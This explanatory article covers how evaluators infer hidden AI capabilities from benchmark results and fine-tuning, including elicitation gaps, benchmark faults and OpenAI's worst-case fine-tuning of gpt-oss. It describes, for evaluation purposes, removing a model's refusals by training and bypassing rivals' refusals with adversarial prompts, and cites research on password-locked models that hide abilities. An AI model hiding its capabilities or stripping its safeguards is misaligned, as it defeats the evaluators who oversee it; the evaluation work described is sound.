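# Inferring hidden AI capabilities from public evaluation results and fine-tuning

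## Public scores, fine-tuning and hidden capabilities

Inferring hidden AI capabilities means using public evidence about AI models to estimate abilities that the evidence does not show directly. This evidence is mainly scores on published tests and how those scores change when someone trains a model further. Safety evaluators make these inferences before a company releases a model, because a determined user may find abilities that the company's own tests missed. Analysts and officials make them to estimate what companies and states have but have not published.

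### Training, fine-tuning and benchmarks

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Developers obtain these numbers in stages rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) outlines these stages.

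In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict missing or upcoming pieces of an enormous body of data, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of information but is awkward to use because it continues text, so a user who types in a question may get back a list of more questions.

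Post-training makes the base model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power while the model works on a problem, rather than from larger models alone.

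Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Developers do it before release, and outsiders can do it afterwards if they have the weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. Some companies also let customers pay to fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas a prompt changes only the model's input, so a fine-tuned model is strictly a different model, though it inherits nearly everything from the old one. Fine-tuning can cost little compared with pretraining. The same report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with a stronger model.

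A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its score supports only limited predictions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. We can expect a similar result on other questions from the same set, but real attackers and defenders face different problems, and the system may do better or worse on those.

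A score depends on both the model and the test setup, including the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the computing time per answer and the number of attempts. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators that default settings can understate what a model can do. The network joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools, more computing or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's published score and its score after stronger elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

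### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Researchers have not agreed on a rigorous definition of a capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer an informal one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses on a set of inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example, the task is to translate single French words into English. A prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not, because success would then reflect the dictionary.

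A capability is hidden from someone when a prompt that brings it out exists and that person does not know it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor and familiar to the developer, and nobody need have concealed anything. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who happened to write in that manner would have recorded a low score for a model that possessed the ability all along. (For their own experiments they hid abilities on purpose, by training models to perform well only when the prompt held a password.)

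Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their sense of "possess" covers what a person could exploit by typing prompts into a company's service, but not what fine-tuning could easily elicit. A model may therefore not possess a capability in this sense and still exhibit it after a short training run, which anyone who holds the weights can carry out. For open-weight models, it is more useful to define a capability as what the model can do on a kind of task under some reasonable setup, including fine-tuning.

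The wider sense brings back the dictionary problem. A thousand demonstrations may draw out a latent ability, which the trained model already had but did not show under ordinary prompting, or they may produce a taught ability, which the model lacked until the fine-tuning data supplied it. Both raise the score after fine-tuning, so the rise alone does not show which occurred. The difference may matter little to someone worried about misuse, since an attacker gets the same ability either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to claim that the original model "could do it all along".

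*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partially present, or robustly present. Each claim needs different evidence. One impressive transcript is enough to refute the claim that a capability is absent, but not to show that it is robustly present.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

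The CyberSecEval 2 benchmark includes tests of whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, programming errors in which input overruns the memory set aside for it. Barnett and Thiergart recount that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of these flaws in the first published tests. Project Naptime, a Google security effort, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

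The 71% is a lower bound because the test showed that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit at least that share of the flaws with suitable scaffolding. The earlier 5% was also a correct lower bound, but it would have been a mistake to read it as an upper bound.

A test score sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but not an upper bound. Let p(s) be the model's success rate under a setup s, and let the capability C be the highest value of p(s) across all reasonable setups. Each test measures p(s) for one setup, so p(s) ≤ C. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says that a claim that a model cannot do something "is only as good as the effort spent asking". To show that C lies below some figure, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable setup, including prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet.

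If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task under setup s, its success rate p(s) is probably below 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The evaluator can infer almost nothing from this about the model's success rate under a different setup. Test results still depend on the setup with current systems. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that raising the usual caps on computing in tests of AI agents changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

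A success must also be genuine and more than luck. It isn't genuine if the model found the answer file in the test environment. Luck matters because a model that solves a problem once in fifty tries on average has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of at least one success in 100 tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this by setting a minimum probability of solving a task, below which success does not count as stable capability. The right minimum depends on the use. A 2% success rate can be enough for someone who can instantly check whether an attack on a computer has worked, but it is too low for a patient who wants a diagnosis.

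The term "upper bound" causes confusion because evaluators also use it for the best performance they can get. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends small tests in which people step in to clear obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, to find the upper bound of what agents can achieve. The results of such tests come closer to C than those of a benchmark run on default settings, but in the logical sense they are still lower bounds on C.

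Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations that rely on observed behaviour cannot set an upper bound on a model's capability. They allow that such evaluations could, in principle, bound what particular people can do with the model. If the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting performance out of the model, their failure is a reason to expect the attackers to fail too. This condition is hard to meet. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this inference naive if it stands alone, since an attacker may put in far more effort, and they give their own testers extra advantages to compensate. Once the weights are public, attackers have nearly the same access as evaluators, and much of that advantage disappears.

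### The same model and other models

"Hidden" also has an everyday meaning unrelated to prompts, which is that a company or a state might keep a whole model to itself. Each meaning involves a different inference, and people arguing about secret AI often confuse the two.

One inference is from a released model's score to that model's full capability. A released model is one that outsiders can use, through downloaded weights or a company's service, so they can test the inference by trying better prompts, adding tools or, where they have the access, fine-tuning. Each higher score they get raises the lower bound on the model's capability, and other people can repeat the experiment.

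The other inference is from released models to models that outsiders cannot test. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. The public learned of this because OpenAI announced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, in general, outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally.

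Suppose a released model scores 40% on a benchmark and outsiders fine-tune it to 70%. This shows that the model can reach 70% with such training, but it is not direct evidence of whether the developer has an unreleased model that scores 90%. Outsiders also cannot add the same 30 points to the next model's published score, because the developer may have trained that model more thoroughly for the task, leaving less to gain. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, while calling it very uncertain, that future systems may rely less on scaffolding, which would shrink the gap from missing tools.

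A large elicitation gap can weaken the case for a secret model. If a well-funded group could reach 70% by fine-tuning an open-weight model, an incident that required 70% doesn't prove that the group built anything better. Researchers can test what the group could do with the public model, but concluding that it also has a stronger one of its own requires further premises about its chips, staff and reasons for secrecy. These premises are especially hard to check for states. Barnett and Thiergart observe that the relevant information is classified and that public evidence supports only limited conclusions.

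### What a testable claim contains

Most public statements about hidden AI capabilities are too loose for any experiment to count against them. A claim that someone could test has to specify:

- the task, with a set of test items, a scoring rule and the success rate that counts as passing;
- the model, by name and version, and whether the user has its weights or only access to a service;
- the actor who is supposed to use it;
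- the data, money and skill available to that actor, since these decide which setups are within reach;
- the date, because people find better prompts, tools and training methods, and what they can get from an unchanged model grows with them.

A company that publishes a test result can supply much of this itself. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, recommends that providers publish their capability results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions.

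The claim that a certain state "has AI that can break into anything" is too vague to test. It includes no task that the AI could fail, no date, and no indication of whether the state built the model or downloaded it. One testable version is that by 31 March 2027, ten security engineers who work for that state, starting from a named open-weight model, can get it to write working attacks on at least 50 of 100 software flaws that no public source describes. They would have $2 million of computing, 5,000 worked examples of past attacks, and at most ten attempts per flaw.

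An independent laboratory could hire ten comparable engineers, give them the same model, budget and amount of data, and see whether they reach 50. If they do, the resources in the claim are sufficient, although this does not show that the state has done the work. If they stop at 20, the claim loses some support, and how much depends on how closely the laboratory's engineers and data match the state's. The experiment does not test the separate claim that the state has trained a stronger model of its own. That claim needs its own task, threshold and date, and different evidence, which can at best make it more or less probable.

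## Reading a published benchmark result

Evaluators who fine-tune a released model usually measure their gain against its published score. If the published test gave the model no tools and the new test does, some of the gain comes from the tools, and the evaluators will wrongly credit it to fine-tuning. They can avoid this by first checking how the original testers obtained the score. Most of the problems they are likely to find make the score underestimate capability, although contamination and faulty tasks can also make it too high.

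### Model version and age

A product name such as ChatGPT covers a series of models that the company replaces over time. Companies also sell cheaper, weaker models under nearly the same name as the strong one, such as GPT-4o mini beside GPT-4o. A test of an old or small model may measure that model accurately, but the result understates the abilities of the best available models if someone reads it as evidence about them.

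*Frontier Lag*, an audit first released in May 2026 and revised that September, measured how common this is in academic work. It searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "GPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The audit sorted these papers into five domains (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning) and a residual category.

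The audit compared each paper's strongest model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Across the 12,668 papers it could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median was lowest in scientific reasoning (3.09 points) and highest in education (12.63). The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

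The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the test date, and for the rest the audit used a date 180 days before publication. The median gap falls to 3.83 points if the assumed delay is 365 days and rises to 14.84 if it is zero. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.52.

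The audit re-ran no experiments, so a large gap also doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is wrong. It found no clear difference in gap size between papers with negative conclusions and those with positive ones, so it doesn't suggest that papers reporting failure had tested unusually old models. The more common fault was in the wording, with an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drawing conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

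### Reasoning settings, tools and scaffolding

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and a setting controls whether and for how long they do. Turning reasoning off usually lowers the score on hard tasks, as does withholding tools the task calls for, such as web search or code execution. Papers often omit these details. Among papers on models capable of reasoning, *Frontier Lag* found the reasoning setting in 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts. Only 5.6% of full texts on tool-capable models disclosed tool use, and 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied. Readers cannot correct for a poor setup that a paper does not disclose, though missing information does not prove the setup was poor.

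Several small losses can compound into a large one. If nine shortcomings each leave 90% of the performance and act independently, 0.9⁹, or about 39%, remains. *Frontier Lag* applies this arithmetic to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, and reduces Claude Opus 4.6's published score from 80.8% to 9.9% through nine downgrades. This is only an illustration, because six of the nine factors are estimates and the other three come from comparisons that also switched to an older model. The ratio is therefore not a sound basis for scaling up other published scores.

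Scaffolding causes similar trouble when readers compare scores from different testers or dates. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and runs 484 of the 500 tasks. A rise in its scores across that date may therefore be partly due to the scaffold. Testers can check their setup by first reproducing a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety did this by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

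Developers do not always take this trouble in their own comparison tables. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (the test report a developer publishes with a model) and notes that Anthropic copied competitors' figures from the competitors' own reports. Differences between scores in such a table can reflect the test setups as well as the models. The scores that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports for its own models need the same care.

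### Token limits and repeated attempts

Tests of AI agents usually limit the steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent can use on a task. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it would have finished with a higher limit, so the limit biases the score downward.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the institute and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, tested larger inference budgets on their private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used tools that let an agent keep track of a long history within a fixed input length. Older and newer models improved with the larger budgets, and models from November 2025 improved more than earlier ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million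 to 50 million tokens.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 percentage points per doubling. On the same trend, gaining another 5.4 points would mean raising the budget to 100 million tokens, and gaining 5.4 more would mean raising it to 200 million. Each run cost only around $10 on average at AISI's token limit, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several repeats of each.

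Irregular proposes choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is an economical place to stop, but it is not the limit of the model's capability, and a well-funded attacker could keep paying beyond it.

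These results come from cyber tasks. AISI notes that findings from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, suggest that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. An evaluator therefore cannot apply AISI's gain per doubling to another benchmark. A low cap is still a serious matter in safety testing because it could produce a low score on a dangerous-capability test. Shah and colleagues describe how developers use such scores to argue that a model needs no protective measures.

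A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Suppose a model scores 30% with one attempt. If it has a 30% chance on every task, ten attempts would raise the score to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the score would stay at 30%. Only the results for individual tasks can distinguish these cases. Users who can check answers and retry may do better than the single-attempt score, but a best-of-ten score is too high for everyone else.

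### Refusals

Scoring programs generally mark a refusal as a wrong answer. This lowers scores most in biology, chemistry and computer security, where safety evaluators most need to know what a model can do. A model that refuses every question scores zero whatever its ability, as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss did in one test.

Two Anthropic models from June 2026 give a rough measure of how much safeguards can lower a benchmark score. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, which it made generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which it did not release to the public, as the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests, and at launch it handed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Agentpedia lists 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which handed requests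 to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials.

The safeguards thus appear to have lowered the score by 3.7 points. If Anthropic had counted every handover as a failure, Fable 5 would have scored between 63.4% (84.3 minus 20.9) and 79.1% (the share of trials without a handover). A different rule for scoring refusals could therefore have widened the gap from 3.7 points to as much as 24.6 without any change in the underlying model.

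Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded handovers from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the firm counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score, while another independent tester, Vals AI, published separate scores with and without them. The combined score helps customers choose a service, but it does not measure either model's capability.

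A biology score for Fable 5 also depends on the date of the test, because Anthropic later sent flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that some safeguards at launch altered the model's behaviour without notifying the user. A tester in those first days could have recorded a lowered score without seeing a refusal that would explain it.

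### Contamination and faulty tasks

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems or answers were in the model's training data. It makes the score too high as an estimate of performance on new problems. Faulty tasks can make a score too high or too low. SWE-bench Verified turned out to have both contamination and faulty tasks.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real fix to a public Python project. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct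 fix that used another name failed.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

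According to the audit, about 82 of the 138 tasks are faulty, which leaves 418 of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all of those and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. Agentpedia lists 95.5% for Mythos 5, so that model must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty tasks. It may have seen the answers in training or guessed what the tests required, and the score cannot show which. Some researchers deal with unequal exposure to a task by training every model on it before comparing them.

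OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor whose public part has 731 tasks. In July 2026, it audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249. Some tests were too strict, and some prompts were misleading or left out requirements, so correct work could fail. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's models on SWE-bench Pro, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the audit.

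### Correcting one score

The best score on SWE-bench Pro at the time of that audit was 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives 80.3% as the score of Claude Fable 5, but Agentpedia lists 80.0% for Fable 5 and 80.3% for Mythos 5. The first correction is therefore to attribute the 80.3% to Mythos 5, which lowers the score of the released model, Fable 5, to 80.0%. Since the two share an underlying model, the 0.3-point difference is also an estimate of how much the safeguards lower the score on this benchmark. The difference is about two tasks and may be only variation between runs.

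Digital Applied reports that Anthropic used maximum effort and averaged five trials, so the score needs no upward correction for the reasoning setting. Better scaffolding, a larger token budget or repeated attempts could each raise the score, but nobody can calculate by how much without running those tests, which outsiders could not do on Mythos 5. The result's age matters only to readers who want to know about current models, and Anthropic already offers a successor to the released version, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

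Readers can at least bound the effect of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means about 587 passes. If B tasks are broken and Mythos 5 passed all of them, it solved 587 − B of the 731 − B sound tasks, which is its lowest possible score on the sound tasks.

| | Agents with a researcher | Panel of engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks (B) | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Sound tasks solved, at least | 387 | 338 |
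| Lowest score on sound tasks | 72.9% | 70.1% |
| Highest score on sound tasks | 100% | 100% |

The highest value is 100% because Mythos 5 passed 587 tasks, more than either count of sound ones. By the agents' count, 531 tasks were sound and about 30 of the broken ones had tests that checked too little, for a total of about 561. Mythos 5 must therefore also have passed at least 26 or so tasks whose faults tend to make correct work fail, or 36 by the engineers' count, unless the reviewers judged some of them too harshly.

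Prior exposure could explain some of those passes. In its February audit, OpenAI found contamination rarer in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete original repair. Measuring the effect of exposure on the score would require new tasks of equal difficulty that no model could have seen. Until someone builds them, 80.3% supports an estimate of 70% to 100% on the sound tasks under Anthropic's setup. Exposure may make that estimate too high for new problems, by an unknown amount.

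## Fine-tuning a released model to estimate its full capability

Tests of an open-weight model as released miss capabilities that users can reach only by fine-tuning it. Worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, is meant to reveal them. The evaluator imitates a capable misuser by training the model to do as well as possible at a dangerous task, then measures its performance.

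The method is most useful before release, because a developer cannot take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update flattered users excessively. It had no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

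### Designing the test

The evaluator first chooses an actor to imitate, since the actor's money, data and skill determine what training is possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on published tools and don't modify weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, chips and expertise comparable to an AI developer's. A strong actor can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so a test that imitates only ordinary users can underestimate the capabilities those users will soon have.

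The budget should cover data and failed runs as well as the final training run. Computing may not be the main expense. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would hinder an attacker.

The choice between supervised fine-tuning and RL depends largely on the available data. Supervised fine-tuning needs good example answers, which can come from experts, a stronger model or the model's own successes. RL needs tasks and a reliable way to score attempts, and it works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally. Computer security suits RL because success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, for example, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text.

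The evaluator also needs separate sets of tasks for training, for choosing among versions of the model, and for the final score. If the same tasks are used to choose a version and to score it, luck inflates the result. Suppose an evaluator saves 20 versions during training, all with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 100 tasks. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, and an evaluator who reports that score will overstate the model's success rate by about nine points.

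An evaluator who gives the fine-tuned model tools also needs to test the original model with them, to separate the effect of the tools from that of fine-tuning. If the original model scores 40% without a web browser and 50% with one, and the fine-tuned model scores 58% with one, the browser added ten points and fine-tuning added eight. An attacker would get the full 18, so both the eight-point and 18-point gains are worth publishing. The evaluator then compares the final score with the scores of human experts and other available models, and with whatever level the developer has defined as dangerous.

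### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this method before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which used a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The researchers assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good RL software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this adversary using the RL system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models, so the simulated adversary probably had better software than most real attackers would.

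OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model only for biology and cybersecurity. They considered it far from High in self-improvement and thought further training unlikely to change that, but they did not fine-tune it to check.

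They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its performance on general science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it expert data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, its weakest area in early tests. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 CTF challenges with a command line and a browser. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. Because many CTF solutions are online, they blocked every site they found that contained one.

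In biology, fine-tuning changed results most visibly on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused to answer and scored 0%, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On protocol debugging, the fine-tuned model stayed below the experts despite the targeted training. One of the debugging tests, TroubleshootingBench, uses 52 protocols from scientists' own laboratory work. Contamination is unlikely because these protocols are not available online.

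Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals. Their tests do not show whether the rest came from abilities the model already had or from abilities it learned during fine-tuning.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with OpenAI's o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
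| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Higher, as it was before fine-tuning |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional CTF challenges | Lower | Not compared |
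| Simulated networks ("cyber ranges") | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Fine-tuning did much less for cybersecurity. The score on professional CTF challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either, because the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, mishandled tools and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these skills before release, which may be why more training added so little.

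### The release decision

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either domain. Part of the argument is a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored no better than o3, so it was probably below High too. Nobody had fine-tuned o3 in the same way, but the argument doesn't require that, because it uses o3's scores only as a level already judged to be below High.

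The inference from the scores to real danger is weaker. Most of the tests are harmless proxies for steps that might hold an attacker back, and none measured whether a novice could do more with the model than without it. It is also uncertain how far a model at o3's level was below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It may not have been far, since OpenAI was by then treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

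Before publishing the study, OpenAI showed a draft and unpublished details of the method to three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent. It added training data on protocol debugging, an uncontaminated test of the same skill, and stronger scaffolding. Each change could have raised the model's score or made it more trustworthy. The reviewers found many gaps even though the study was well funded, which suggests that a developer's first attempt at a worst-case estimate may fall well short of the true worst case.

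### Rival models that had no such training

OpenAI also asked whether the release would make biological misuse easier than existing open-weight models already did. The comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used adversarial prompts and repeated sampling to get around those models' refusals. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what browsing would add.

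Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning raises gpt-oss from 60% to 70% on a test where an untuned rival scores 62%. Gpt-oss appears to lead by eight points. But if the same training would also add ten points to the rival's score, the rival would lead by two.

For the release decision, this error is on the safe side, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it is and so exaggerates what the release would add. Wallace and colleagues argue similarly that most differences in setup favoured their model, so a rival that still outscored it was probably more capable. In a more even comparison, between the released gpt-oss without browsing and the untuned rivals, they found that at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* concludes that the release was unlikely to significantly advance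 the state of the art in biology among open-weight models.

The same figures would be misleading as a ranking of the models by full capability. The study did not test whether DeepSeek's model can do less than gpt-oss in a determined attacker's hands, though the table above could give that impression.

Comparing each release with its predecessors can also obscure a cumulative rise in capability, even when the comparison is fair. If five releases in a row each score three points above the best existing open-weight model, these small increases raise the available capability by 15 points in total. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, and Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

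Later evaluations seem to have done little about the imbalance. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Much of their evidence dates from 2025, so they may have missed more recent cases. Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, but find that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a more cautious release, in which selected security partners tested the model before the company published the weights. Such early access gives outsiders time to find problems, but it doesn't show how the model compares with rivals after equal training.

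A fair comparison would give every model the same data, tools and computing budget, and tune the training settings separately for each, since settings that suit one model may fail on another. With three rivals, this would take roughly four times the resources needed to train one model, which Wallace and colleagues did not have. A less demanding option is to fine-tune only the strongest rival, which at least shows whether the apparent lead survives.

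### What a small budget can buy

A seven-figure budget suits tests that imitate a wealthy attacker, but large gains in capability can cost far less. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues gave their imagined adversary eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They also ruled out help from human experts or stronger models, so any improvement had to come from the model itself and feedback from its tasks.

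They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming, with existing scaffolding for CTF challenges. The main test set had 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students, and another 54 tasks served for development. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. The researchers then tried five ways of improving it:

- giving it more attempts at each task;
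- allowing more rounds of commands and replies within an attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the scaffolding.

Within the $36 budget, rewriting the instructions worked best. It raised performance by more than 40% relative to the original, to over 81% of the tasks solved, and also worked better than retrying the tasks. Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because the adversary has to collect development tasks, run the model on them, train it and check the result before gaining anything.

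Fine-tuning still worked with very little data. The model's own successes on the development tasks provided only 33 training examples. After five passes through them, the fine-tuned model did better than the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. Ten passes improved the single-attempt score on the development tasks but made the model's answers less varied, so it gained less from retrying. An evaluator who looked only at single attempts might choose the ten-pass version and underestimate what an attacker could achieve by retrying.

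To estimate the value of retries, Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times. If c of those runs succeed, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from the 12 is a success is

pass@k = 1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a task with three successes, allowing four attempts gives 1 − 126/495, or about 75%, compared with 25% for one attempt.

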